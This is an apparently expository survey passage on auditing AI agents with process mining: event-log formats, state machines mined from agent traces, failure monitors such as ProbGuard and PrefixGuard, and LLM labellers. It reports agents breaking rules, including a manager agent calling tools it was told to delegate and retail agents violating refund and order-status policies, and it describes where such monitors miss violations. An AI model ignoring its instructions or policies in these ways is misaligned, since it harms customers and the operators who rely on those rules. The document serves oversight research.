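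Some methods for testing agents rely on the same assumption as the early miners. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) builds a model of correct behaviour from two to ten successful runs and separates essential steps from acceptable variation. In a preliminary evaluation, a model built from three runs detected every product bug. But with only three runs, an unnecessary step that an agent takes in 80% of runs has a 51% chance of appearing in all of them.

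An auditor can't apply Gabel and Su's test to an agent unchanged, because many norms aren't needed to finish the task. Once its lock is removed, a refund tool will pay an unverified customer just as well as a verified one. If "works" means that the money arrives, the test would reject both the identity check and the four-eyes principle. The auditor can still use the test's intervention, which is to change one possible cause of the order of steps, keep everything else the same and watch what the agent does. With simulated customers and payments, the shop can repeat this hundreds of times without harming anyone.

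In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) tested whether the order in which records are listed affects which one an agent reads first. They gave three models retail and airline tasks in which the agent could usefully start with either of two records, then reversed the order of the list. The share of runs in which the agent read a particular record first fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. With one model, it fell from 96.7% to zero in the retail tasks. A miner working on logs from the original layout would have found a strong rule about which record comes first, when the agents were mostly following the list. This fits a finding in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) that tools, tasks and prompts seem to shape the structure of agents' behaviour more than the model does.

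Li and colleagues also show how an auditor can misread an experiment that removes an instruction. In another set of retail tasks, one model followed its plan closely, reading record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first and in only 0.3% when the plan put B first. With no plan, it still read A first in 85% of runs. An auditor who compared only the A-first plan with no plan could wrongly conclude that the plan barely mattered, because that plan matched what the model usually did anyway. Similarly, if the shop deletes the identity-check policy from the prompt and the agent keeps checking, the agent may still have been following the policy before the deletion.

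For the refund rule, the shop could try three changes, one at a time:

| Change in the sandbox | The agent still checks identity | The agent stops checking |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has already proved their identity by logging in | The check does not depend on being needed. The cause may be a habit, a lock or a policy that the agent applies literally. | The agent responds to the purpose of the check, or skips steps that seem useless. |
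| The refund tool no longer blocks unverified refunds | The lock was not the only cause. A habit or a norm may remain. | The lock was keeping the order in place. |
| The customer is in a hurry and asks to skip the check | The agent puts the check ahead of the request. This is some evidence of a norm. | The check gives way to pressure, so any norm is weak. |

The results will often be mixed. Suppose the agent checks identity before all 100 test refunds with the lock on, and before 60 of 100 with it off. The lock then accounts for 40 of the checks, and something else accounts for the other 60. The shop should also look at the refund tool's description, which the agent reads. If the description still requires customer verification, the agent may be following it even with the lock off. Changing the code and the description separately would show which one matters.

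The first row of the table also shows that a check can reflect a norm even if an employee stops doing it. An employee who knows the reason for the check may sensibly skip it for a customer who has already passed one. The shop should therefore include cases where the check is inconvenient but still needed, as in the third row.

### Why persistence does not prove a norm

Agents also stick to routines that have stopped working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models several groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice during each session. After a change to a group that had never been reliable before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not use the working tools on 57% of turns, compared with 19% when nothing had changed. Nobody had told it to prefer the failing tools, and they did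 not help the user. Similarly, in *ToolAnchor* (2026), an agent with specialised training kept relying mainly on its original tools after it received new ones, while general-purpose agents readily used the new tools.

An agent that keeps checking identity after the shop removes the lock may be doing the same thing. A routine can also survive a direct instruction without being a norm. Ye added a prompt that told the agents to reuse whatever had worked last and to switch after a failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's score for using only the reliable tools rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but MiMo-V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15.

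A more informative test varies who asks the agent to skip the check. If the agent treats the check as the shop's rule, it should stop when the shop withdraws the policy but continue when only a customer objects. If the check is just a habit, the agent would probably respond the same way to both, continuing if the habit is strong and stopping if it is weak. The agent could also have learned to obey operators over customers in general, so the shop should repeat the test with a harmless routine that no policy requires, such as looking up the order before checking identity. If the agent also keeps that routine when customers object and drops it when the shop asks, the results show whom the agent obeys but little about how it treats the identity check.

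## Turning agent traces into event logs: a simulated coffee shop

The software around AI agents stores detailed records of model calls and tool calls, mainly so that engineers can debug individual runs. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) point out that these records lack the standard activity types that process mining requires, so they aren't ready to be mined. Vu and colleagues, who work at the business software company SAP, designed an event format for agents and tried it on a simulated coffee shop.

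### From an espresso order to an event log

Four agents run the shop. The Order Agent takes orders, the Inventory Agent manages the stock, the Barista Agent makes the drinks and the Customer Service Agent decides on refunds. The format sorts what happens into six types of event:

| Event type | What it records |
|---|---|
| prompt | a message from the customer |
| agent_start | an agent begins its task |
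| call_llm | a call to the language model, with its tokens, cost and any reasoning text |
| execute_tool | a call to a tool, with the tool's name and arguments |
| transfer_to_agent | one agent delegates work to another |
| agent_finish | an agent ends its task |

The format follows XES, a standard for event logs, so existing process-mining software can read it.

One order in the log starts with a customer asking for an espresso for Max:

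| Time (seconds after 09:28) | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 38.479 | prompt | the customer's message |
| 38.482 | agent_start | Order Agent |
| 38.483 | call_llm | gpt-4.1, 372 tokens in, 27 tokens out, 691 milliseconds |
| 39.178 | execute_tool | process_order, with the order and the customer's name, 3.7 seconds |

To turn the raw records into this log, a converter has to give all four events the same case identifier, assign each one a type and copy over the details. The times seem to be start times, because the model call would then have ended at 39.174 seconds, just before the tool call. An analyst can use start times and durations to tell whether two calls overlapped.

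A miner also needs one activity name per event, and the format provides both the technical type from the table and a readable name, such as "[Order Agent] starts". If the analyst picks the technical type, an identity check and a refund are both named execute_tool, so no rule can distinguish between them.

### What the coffee-shop log showed

Eighteen practitioners used the agents for an hour and generated 371 runs. All four agents ran on gpt-4.1. Vu and colleagues deliberately caused some of the failures, including hallucinations and loops, so the log can't show how often such agents fail in a real business.

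The analysis began with a chart of which activities directly followed which. The Order Agent called process_order 348 times. It handed work to the Inventory Agent 191 times and to the Customer Service Agent 66 times. The Inventory Agent checked the stock 249 times and passed 180 orders to the Barista Agent.

These counts describe what the agents did. To find mistakes, Vu and colleagues compared the runs with a specification. They found that the Order Agent had left out calculate_total, the step that works out the price. The Barista Agent had skipped estimate_prep_time and then remade an item, which the specification didn't provide for.

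The rule that an order needs a total comes from the researchers' specification, not from the log. They don't explain how they wrote the specification, or whether the missing total was one of the induced failures. If the Order Agent's instructions didn't mention a total, the agent broke a rule that nobody had given it. Vu and colleagues also write that such checks reveal when agents put customer satisfaction ahead of compliance, but a skipped step alone can't show that, because the agent may have overlooked the step.

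Whether a skipped estimate counts as a violation depends on the specification. The Barista Agent estimated the preparation time before making 13 of 17 similar orders and skipped the estimate for the other four. Vu and colleagues present the missing estimate here as a variation between runs that all finished, although they counted it as a violation in the other analysis. The mined rule "no preparation before an estimate" has a confidence of 76%, but the shop can't tell from that figure whether the estimate is compulsory.

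The log also shows that the 371 runs used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or less than three cents each. The Customer Service Agent used 604,000 tokens, while the others used about a million each, but it had less to do. If the Customer Service and Inventory Agents worked only on handovers from the Order Agent, the first used about 9,200 tokens per handover and the second about 5,200.

The practitioners then explored dashboards of these results for half an hour and filled in a survey. Fourteen of the 18 listed process variants among the most valuable insights, while nine listed agent performance and eight listed compliance. Fifteen reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 13 found the insights helpful or very helpful. The main barriers they saw to using the method were compliance requirements, integration with existing tools and a lack of skills.

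The survey measured perceived usefulness, as Vu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants didn't have to find a known failure in the log, so the study doesn't show that the dashboards help people catch one. SAP also has a commercial interest in whether the dashboards are useful, since its page for software architects, *Agent Behavior Mining*, describes a planned product of this kind.

### What counts as one case

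Vu and colleagues treat each conversation as one case and assume that the customer sticks to one request. Their software can't split a conversation if the topic changes. Defining a case differently can reverse the result.

Suppose a customer, Ana, opens a chat in the morning to change her address. The agent verifies her identity and updates the address. In the same chat, Ana asks for a refund, and the agent gives it without checking her identity again. In the afternoon she opens a second chat and gets another refund, also without a new identity check.

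| One case is | Traces | Cases with a refund that keep the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| a task | ⟨verify_identity, change_address⟩, ⟨issue_refund⟩, ⟨issue_refund⟩ | 0 of 2 |
| a conversation | ⟨verify_identity, change_address, issue_refund⟩, ⟨issue_refund⟩ | 1 of 2 |
| a customer | ⟨verify_identity, change_address, issue_refund, issue_refund⟩ | 1 of 1 |

The rule's confidence is 0%, 50% or 100% depending on how the log is divided into cases, although the agent's actions are the same. The right division depends on how long the shop considers an identity check valid, which no mining program can find in the log. Longer cases make it easier to satisfy rules that require one event somewhere before another, but harder to satisfy rules that forbid two events in the same case, because a customer's whole history is more likely to contain both.

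Some options may also be missing from the log. The AI conventions in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, call for a conversation identifier only when one is available.

### How fine the activities are

The names of the activities matter as much as the cases. In another invented run, the agent sends a code to the customer's phone, issues the refund and only then confirms the code:

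| Step | What the agent does | Label by tool | Label by tool and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends a code to the customer's phone | verify_identity | send_code |
| 2 | pays the refund | issue_refund | issue_refund |
| 3 | confirms the code that the customer enters | verify_identity | confirm_code |

When events are labeled by tool, the rule "no refund before an identity check" becomes Precedence(verify_identity, issue_refund), which the run satisfies. The same run violates the rule when the finer labels turn it into Precedence(confirm_code, issue_refund). Both sets of labels are accurate, but the tool labels don't show that the refund went to someone who hadn't yet proved who they were.

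An event log may also need to record which agent acted. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) ran a multi-agent calculator 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, and labelled each event with both the agent and the tool. A manager agent had instructions to delegate the work and never call tools itself, yet in most runs it called the arithmetic tools directly. With only tool labels, the log would have shown ordinary additions and divisions. Because the breach was so common, anyone mining the log for frequent patterns would have reported it as the rule.

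Fournier and colleagues had the written instructions to compare with the log. They asked a language model whether the instructions contained one of the mined patterns, that either the calculator agent or the manager does the addition after a division. The model matched the pattern to an instruction that gives the order of operations but not who should do them. To fix this, the researchers proposed giving the manager an explicitly empty list of tools.

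Finer labels leave less evidence for each candidate rule. If the shop splits each of its five activities into three, the number of ordered pairs of activities rises from 20 to 210.

Labels that are too fine can also make orderly work look chaotic. Tax found that grouping small events into larger activities can reveal structure that isn't visible in the original log, and developed a method that learns the grouping from examples. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (2025) warns that process mining usually assumes each event corresponds to a well-understood activity, which isn't always true of low-level logs. An agent may therefore seem to follow no rules only because its log is badly labelled.

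*Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) automates some of this work by grouping model calls that share a system prompt (the standing instructions for a model), so nobody has to define activities for each agent. This works best if each prompt covers only one task. If a single prompt covers both refunds and account deletions, the method would put both in the same group.

### Shared objects and parallel agents

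An order can contain several drinks, and many orders draw on the same stock, but a traditional log assigns every event to exactly one case. Suppose an order consists of a latte and an espresso. The Barista Agent estimates the latte's preparation time, makes the latte, and then makes the espresso without an estimate. If the order is the case, the trace is ⟨estimate, prepare, prepare⟩ and the rule "no preparation before an estimate" holds. If each drink is a separate case, the espresso's trace is ⟨prepare⟩, which breaks the rule.

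The first option causes what *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) calls divergence, where a case contains several events of the same type that have no causal connection. The second option causes convergence, where the log repeats one event in several cases. The order has one total, but a calculate_total event would appear in the traces of both drinks. If the agent skipped this step, the log would show two breaches for one mistake. *Defining Cases and Variants for Object-Centric Event Data* (2022) explains that reducing such data to one kind of case also removes every event that doesn't involve the chosen kind of object, so a log organised by drink would lose a delivery of paper cups.

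Object-centric logs avoid this by linking each event to all the objects involved, such as an order, two drinks and a carton of milk. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses them because forcing each event into one case distorts the data. Vu and colleagues kept the traditional format because the alternatives need new or adapted mining algorithms, though they acknowledge that object-centric logs may better suit complex systems with many agents. Analysts using object-centric logs still have to choose what counts as a case. *Defining Cases and Variants* proposes treating a case as a graph of connected events, so they must decide which connections count. If sharing a carton of milk counts, a whole morning's orders could become one case.

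The coffee-shop agents act one step at a time, and Vu and colleagues leave concurrent agents to future research. If two agents worked on the same order at once, their events would be interleaved in one trace. A mining algorithm might then produce a rule that stock checks come before price calculations, when they come first only because the stock system is faster. Analysts can reduce this risk by mining each agent's events separately and looking for rules between agents only where one hands work to the other and so has to go first.

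### Language models as labellers

Tool calls already have names, so a fixed program can label them, as researchers have done to mine state machines from agent traces. Messages are harder to label because an agent can ask for a booking number in dozens of ways. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model read all the conversations, write a shared list of activities and label each turn from the list. Requests for a "reservation code" and a "booking reference" get the same label. For one airline agent, this produced 46 activities and 54 transitions between them. The labels depend only on the visible text, so a message saying a booking has been cancelled gets the same label whether or not the agent cancelled it.

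A language model could also skip the labels, read the whole log and report which rules the agent broke. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared this with a method in which the model decides only which simple statements are true at each step, such as "the agent has picked up a package". After each step, an algorithm rewrites the rule as what still has to happen. For example, "pick something up and later put it down" becomes "put it down" after the pickup. The agent has satisfied the rule when nothing is left to do, and has violated it when no continuation could satisfy it.

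They tested six models on logs from three simulated environments, using labels computed from the simulation itself as the correct answers:

| Environment | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Delivering packages by truck | 77% to 79% |
| Cooking a meal | 87% to 99% |
| Science experiments | 98% to 99% |

Only the smallest model scored below 98% on the cooking logs, but all six models got more than a fifth of the labels wrong on the truck logs. A larger model probably wouldn't help much there.

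Despite these errors, using a model to label steps and an algorithm to check them found violations more reliably than asking a model to judge directly in all three environments. Small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had more trouble with the order of events than with recognising them. The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm because the correct verdicts came from the same algorithm with perfect labels, so a judge lost points whenever it read the English rule differently from the formula.

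To isolate the problem, Alamdari and colleagues ran a second experiment with logs of random animals, shapes and colours. They asked models whether each log as a whole satisfied a rule, such as that one event occurs and another occurs later, and varied the gap between the two events from one step to 1,000. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about ten steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this simple rule well, but their accuracy also fell with a more complex one. Adding more rules or more details per step also lowered accuracy, and more precise wording did not reliably help.

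The first experiment used models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best available. Current models may be much better judges. The second experiment also gave the models no tools, whereas an agent today could write a short program to check the rule, which would also leave the checking to an algorithm. If the labels are correct, any violation the algorithm reports is real. The algorithm also lists the steps behind each verdict, so a reviewer can check a few labels instead of rereading the run.

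The auditing version of the method restarts a rule after every verdict so that it can catch repeated violations. This can cause false alarms with the refund rule. An identity check satisfies the precedence formula, the rule restarts, and the refund that follows then counts as a refund with no check before it. The shop should restart this rule only after a violation.

High accuracy can also mislead when an activity is rare. The invented log of 1,000 runs has at least 2,780 events that aren't account deletions. If a model mislabelled 1% of them as deletions, it would add about 28 false deletions to the five real ones. The shop should label events with the tool's name wherever there is one and use the language model only for free text.

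### Arguments, content and reasons

A log of actions can omit most of what an auditor wants to know about each action. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises developers not to record instructions, messages or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Tool arguments and results are also optional. Without them, the shop's log would show that the agent called verify_identity, but not for whom or with what result. The conventions require an error code when a call ends in an error, but correctly rejecting a customer is not an error, so the log would look the same whether or not the customer passed.

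Arguments also show which events belong together. In the trace ⟨verify_identity, verify_identity, issue_refund, issue_refund⟩, the agent may have verified Ana and Ben but refunded Ana twice. In *Enhancing Declare Maps Based on Event Correlations*, Bose, Maggi and van der Aalst match events by the values they share, such as a customer number. Their program learns which values tend to match from cases where an event has only one possible partner, then uses them to pair events in ambiguous cases. On a log from a Dutch hospital, this method also removed many uninteresting constraints from the diagram.

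Recording more creates a privacy problem, and SAP warns that personal data may remain in traces even after anonymisation. The shop doesn't need names for matching, so it could replace each customer's name with a unique code and use that code throughout the log.

Some evidence is outside the agent's log. If a supervisor reverses an unchecked refund, for example, the reversal may appear only in the payment system. SAP's planned product first analyzes agents in isolation, and SAP describes combining their logs with those of the wider business as the next step.

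An agent's reasons are the hardest part to recover. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and Vu and colleagues' format has a field for it. A note that "the policy requires a check first" would be better evidence of a norm than the order of two tool calls. But some models produce no such text, and others provide it only with certain settings. The coffee-shop runs used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released as a model without a separate reasoning stage, so the field was probably empty. The study therefore offers little evidence on whether recorded reasoning can explain a skipped step.

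Even when a trace includes the agent's reasoning, that text is another output of the model and may leave out what caused the action. An agent could cite the policy even if it ran the check out of habit. Reasoning is easier to use when it mentions something the shop can look up. If an agent skipped the check before a refund and had written that a product recall made it unnecessary, the shop can find out whether there was a recall and whether it covered that customer's order.

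## State machines mined from twelve sets of agent traces

The analysis of the coffee-shop log began with a chart of which activities directly followed which. *Automata from Agent Traces* turns such charts into finite-state machines and uses them to predict an agent's next step and whether its run will fail. The study covers twelve public sets of agent traces, from coding and web browsing to customer service. The machines are small, and they replay nearly every step of runs that weren't used to build them. But a run that replays perfectly is no more likely to have succeeded than other runs, and the machines can't express a rule such as "no refund before an identity check".

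### From messages to a machine

The method has four steps:

1. A fixed program gives each message an activity name. For a tool call, this is the tool's name. For a coding agent that types commands, it is a category such as "search" or "edit". Most other messages get a label for the sender and the type of content. This produces 6 to 42 activities per dataset.
2. The program arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Traces share a branch for as long as they are identical and split at the first difference.
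3. It merges all points in the tree that come directly after the same activity.
4. It deletes any transition that occurred only once in the whole log, unless that is the only way out of a state.

A small invented log has 500 runs of ⟨verify_identity, look_up_order, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩ and 500 of ⟨look_up_order, close_ticket⟩. Its prefix tree has a starting point, four more points on the first branch and two on the second. Merging joins the two look-up points and the two closing points, which leaves five states, one for the start and one for each activity.

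The fourth step, like the filters for rare runs, can remove what an auditor most needs to see, such as a single account deletion right after a failed identity check.

| Dataset | Task | Traces | Activities | States | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | coding | 500 | 9 | 10 | 1.000 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 2,000 | 24 | 25 | 0.999 |
| Mind2Web | web browsing | 500 | 7 | 8 | 1.000 |
| WebArena | web browsing | 8,337 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 |
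| AgentNet | desktop software | 5,000 | 24 | 25 | 1.000 |
| OSWorld | desktop software | 2,166 | 26 | 27 | 0.997 |
| GUI-Odyssey | phone apps | 7,735 | 6 | 7 | 1.000 |
| Who & When | teams of agents | 184 | 8 | 9 | 1.000 |
| τ²-bench airline | customer service | 800 | 17 | 18 | 1.000 |
| τ²-bench retail | customer service | 1,824 | 18 | 19 | 1.000 |
| τ²-bench telecom | customer service | 1,824 | 42 | 43 | 1.000 |
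| ATBench | safety tests | 1,000 | 14 | 15 | 1.000 |

The researchers built each machine from 80% of the traces and replayed the rest on it. Fitness here is the share of a trace's steps for which the machine has a transition, averaged over traces. It can be high even when a fair number of runs deviate. A SWE-agent trace has 87 steps on average, so one step that the machine doesn't allow lowers its fitness only to 0.989. An average of 0.999 could therefore mean that about one run in 11 contains such a step.

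### Stability and shuffled traces

The workshop abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* reports "zero structural variance" when the researchers divide the traces differently. The full paper reports identical state counts over five random splits, but notes that counts can differ by a few states because some samples lack rare commands. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number of states is always the number of activities plus one, so a stable count means only that the same activities turn up in each sample.

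The researchers' web article, also titled *Automata from Agent Traces*, offers as further support the claim that three different algorithms arrive at nearly the same number of states. But the researchers set that number for one of them, a hidden Markov model, to match their own machine, and another, Alergia, needed 149 states on WebArena instead of 25.

The paper also estimates how many runs it takes to see every transition. If a transition appears in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *N* independent runs all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most e^(−*Np*). For *r* transitions, the chance of missing at least one is at most *r* × e^(−*Np*). Keeping this below δ requires

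*N* ≥ ln(*r*/δ) / *p*

With 51 transitions, each in at least 1% of runs, about 690 runs give a 95% chance of seeing them all. If the rarest transition appears in 0.5% of runs, as account deletion does in the main invented log, the number of runs needed doubles to about 1,390. The formula doesn't account for the fourth step, which deletes any transition that appears in the log fewer than two times.

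To check that the machines don't accept everything, the researchers replayed altered traces and random sequences on them. The machines rejected all the random sequences and at least 99.9% of real traces with their events shuffled. They also rejected 77% to 100% of traces with one activity replaced by another, and 61% to 98% of traces with one activity removed.

A rule that only requires tool calls and replies to alternate could achieve the shuffling result. For a run of ten calls, each followed by a reply, only one in 184,756 ways of ordering the calls and replies alternates correctly from the first call to the last reply, so the rule would reject nearly every shuffled trace. Removing activities is a harder test and closer to an auditor's concern, since a skipped check is a missing event. On the three customer-service datasets, the machines missed between 20% and 39% of the removals.

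### Fitness and failed runs

The most useful result for auditors is that fitness did not reliably separate successful runs from failed ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

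Low fitness predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Nearly all runs replay perfectly whether they succeed or fail, so nearly every comparison between a failed run and a successful one is a tie. The machines were also built from both failed and successful runs. In the SWE-agent data, 1,666 of the 2,000 runs failed, so a run that fits the machine mostly resembles failed runs. In the customer-service data, separate machines for successes and failures had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents took each transition.

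Other features predicted outcomes much better. For each state, the researchers recorded how often a run visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. They added measures of surprise, defined as −log₂ of a step's probability, so a step with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits. A classifier trained on these features and the known outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out telecom runs, and 0.77 to 0.90 on the other seven real datasets with usable labels.

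For SWE-agent, which tries to fix software bugs, the strongest feature was whether the run reached the "submit" state. This happened in 94.8% of successes and 55.7% of failures. Applied to all 2,000 runs, the percentages give roughly these counts:

| SWE-agent runs | Submitted | Did not submit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 317 | 17 |
| Failed | 928 | 738 |
| Share that succeeded | 25% | 2% |

A run without a submission almost certainly failed, though a run with one may also have failed. Using a missing submission as the only risk score would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The corresponding Declare rule, Existence(submit), does not need a state machine.

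Many other features can also be calculated without the state machine. Each state stands for one activity, so the number of visits to a state is the number of times the activity occurred. In a comparison on SWE-agent, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.81 with the state features and 0.79 with counts and statistics from the activity sequences. Most of the predictive information was therefore available without the machine, and some of the rest probably came from message lengths and errors.

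The researchers also simulated a monitor that stops a SWE-agent run when it loops too much or visits too few different states. It caught 95.5% of failures, on average after 32% of the run, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures. But 84.3% of all test runs were failures. These figures imply that the monitor would also have stopped about 84% of the successful runs. A much stricter threshold on looping stopped no successful runs but caught only 11.3% of failures. Looping isn't always a bad sign, since successful runs on WebArena looped more than failed ones.

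### What the last activity leaves out

A machine with one state per activity keeps no record of anything before the last activity. The small invented log shows the consequence. In that log, an identity check comes before every refund, so Precedence(verify_identity, issue_refund) has a confidence of 100%. Now replay two traces on the machine:

| Trace | Every step allowed by the machine? | Check before the refund? |
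|---|---|---|
| ⟨verify_identity, look_up_order, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩ | yes | yes |
| ⟨look_up_order, issue_refund, close_ticket⟩ | yes | no |

The second trace never occurred in the log, yet it has a fitness of 1. Some runs start with a look-up, and some refunds come straight after a look-up, so the machine allows both steps. After the look-up, the machine is in the same state whether or not the agent checked the customer's identity. To tell these cases apart, it would need two look-up states, one for verified customers and one for the rest. The paper acknowledges that a trace can replay perfectly if each pair of neighbouring activities appears in the log.

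The method can therefore find only rules about immediate succession. SWE-smith's machine contains 17 of the 90 transitions that its ten states and nine activities allow. Each of the 73 missing transitions amounts to a ban on one activity immediately following another. This is the weakest type of prohibition in the Declare hierarchy, and inferring it here depends on the closed-world assumption.

The machine can lose even immediate succession between actions if the log includes replies. In the SWE-agent data, the environment's response to each command is logged as a user message, and these messages make up about half of all events. The machine is in the same state after every such message, whether the agent has just searched, edited or run a test. In the shop's log, a "tool reply" event between the identity check and the refund would likewise hide which tool had replied.

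Agents can usually base their next action on more than their last one, because the model can read the earlier conversation. *A Trace-Based, Memory-Constrained Theory of Agentic AI* (Koohestani, 2025) treats memory as an explicit part of the agent, which may have a limited buffer, a stack of unfinished tasks or external storage it can read and write. A last-action machine summarises such an agent's behaviour, and is small partly because it leaves out the memory.

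### From "minimal" to "compact"

The claims about the machine's size changed between versions. The workshop abstract calls the machine "provably minimal". The web article, dated June 2026, describes a procedure that merges points in the tree with identical futures, and concludes that no smaller machine could reproduce the observed behaviour. It also says that the machine has one state per activity, which generally results from a different procedure. The newest version of the paper merges points by last activity, calls the machine "compact" and says that it isn't the minimal one for the observed traces.

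The correction is right. The smallest machine that accepts only a finite list of traces can't contain a loop, because repeating the loop would produce infinitely many traces. But the published machines have many loops, such as a coding agent's cycle of editing and testing.

The machine isn't necessarily the smallest one that accepts the same traces. If two tool calls can only lead to the same kind of reply, merging their states doesn't change which traces the machine accepts. If the machine only had to replay the log, a single state that allows every activity would be enough. Gold's theorem is a separate limit, and the paper acknowledges that its method can't recover the process that generated the traces from positive examples alone.

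The change also raises a question about one of the prediction results. Adding the machine's state to a predictor that already used the preceding activities lowered its average error by 0.155 bits. If the state is just the last activity, it adds no information, so the gain must come from the way the predictor combines its counts or from an earlier form of the machine.

A machine built from the traces of four language models replayed each model's runs perfectly, but that is nearly guaranteed when all four contributed to it. A better test is to build the machine from one model's traces and replay another's. Average fitness in that test was 0.96 to 0.99, which suggests that the models take similar steps. Failure prediction transferred less well between models, with the average AUROC falling from 0.88 to 0.79.

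### Markov chains and the question of fit

Adding probabilities to the transitions turns a last-action machine into a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. The chain can estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, even if no logged run did. The estimate can be wrong if actions before the last one also affect what the agent does next.

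In the small invented log, half of the runs begin with a look-up, and half of all look-ups lead straight to a refund. The fitted chain reproduces the frequency of every transition, but it gives a 25% probability (0.5 × 0.5) that a run starts with a look-up and then issues a refund without a check. This would be a serious breach, and it never happens in the 1,000 observed runs.

A test of fit can catch this. One test is to generate many artificial logs from the chain and compare them with the real log on something the chain wasn't fitted to, such as the number of unchecked refunds. Here the chain would produce about 250 per log, so the analyst would reject it at once. Another is to check whether steps before the current one help predict the next, which they shouldn't if the chain is right.

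The figures in *Automata from Agent Traces* allow a rough version of the second test. For SWE-agent, the average uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two. Adding a third activity barely reduces it. The second-to-last activity therefore removes about a quarter of the uncertainty that the last one leaves, probably because the last event is often just the environment's reply. For SWE-smith, the reduction is about 13%. These averages can't rule out a rare dependence over a longer distance, and a refund rule may be one.

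ProbGuard, an earlier method, fits a Markov chain and raises an alarm when the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps is too high. People normally define its states and unsafe conditions by hand, such as a fork being in the microwave while it is on. *Automata from Agent Traces* had no such definitions for its datasets, so it used the last activity as the state and picked unsafe activities by their association with failure. This version of ProbGuard had an average AUROC of 0.64 on five datasets, compared with 0.82 for the paper's own features.

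They attribute part of the gap to ProbGuard having only one state per activity, with too few visits to each. But their own machine also has one state per activity, so the difference more likely comes from the message lengths, error rates and trained classifier. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how ProbGuard would perform with well-chosen states.

*ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help group the agent's actions and observations into categories, then a learning algorithm to infer hidden states from the resulting traces. *ATLAS* contrasts this with ProbGuard and a similar method, Trace2Chain, in which the analyst specifies the states. Inferred states can record earlier events that affect what happens next. In the small invented log, a look-up after an identity check always leads to a refund and a look-up without one never does, so an algorithm that merges only states with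 similar futures would keep the two look-ups as separate states.

Some of Alergia's extra states may serve the same purpose, since it also merges states by comparing what follows them. But a machine that represents rules better can still be worse at predicting outcomes, and the extra states didn't help predict failure. With the same kinds of features, Alergia's machines had a lower AUROC on eight of nine datasets.

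### Checking supplied rules with PrefixGuard

PrefixGuard, also from 2026, combines the two purposes. A small neural network learns to sort an agent's steps into 16 or 32 event types and to predict whether the run will soon fail. A second program builds a state machine from the event types and assigns each state a failure risk. The machines had about 5 to 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the network's performance at ranking risky moments.

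Its designers then added a rule: between any two actions that change data, the agent must read data. They ran the rule's automaton alongside the learned machine, the same product construction that Di Ciccio and colleagues used to find contradictions. This divided the visits to one of the machine's states into three groups:

| Status of the rule | Visits | Estimated risk of failure within three steps |
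|---|---|---|
| The agent may change data | 283 | 9.8% |
| The agent must read before the next change | 53 | 15.8% |
| The agent has broken the rule | 69 | 30.8% |

Without the rule, all 405 visits had the same estimated risk, 13.8%. The automaton adds the memory that the last-action machine lacks. For the refund rule, it would record whether the agent had checked the customer's identity at any earlier step.

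A second test used five more specific rules for τ²-bench's retail agents. For example, an agent may cancel an order only while it is pending, and a refund must go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. The learned machine contained paths that violated each of the five rules. But a machine can join parts of different runs into a path that no agent took, as in the invented refund example, so PrefixGuard checked each suspected violation against the original run before counting it.

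The confirmed violations occurred in 21 of 265 successful runs (7.9%) and 19 of 94 failed ones (20.2%). The higher rate among failures is less surprising because the designers had found the five types of rule by inspecting failures, although they fixed the definitions before counting. Just over half of the 40 runs that broke a rule still succeeded, so a monitor that predicts failure well could miss most of the breaches an auditor cares about.

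In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return other items, and preferred the exchange if both weren't possible. One agent processed the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. Another made the exchange first and then attempted the return. Both broke the rule about order status, but only the first left the customer without the exchange. In five of the successful runs with violations, the retail software rejected none of the agent's actions, so the written policy was stricter than the software.

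The designs differ in whether they find rules, check them or predict failure:

| Design | Rules about earlier events | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Last-action machine | can't express them | fitness is no better than guessing |
| Classifier using features of each state | doesn't look for them | predicts it, given labelled runs |
| ProbGuard | depends on the states and unsafe conditions people define | estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state |
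| *ATLAS* | inferred states may reflect them, but need interpretation | aims to describe strategies |
| PrefixGuard | checks rules that people supply | predicts it, given labelled runs |

None of these designs would output "no refund before an identity check" as a candidate rule, but a Declare miner can because it has a template for precedence.

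## From mined rules to agent guardrails: the Commitizen project

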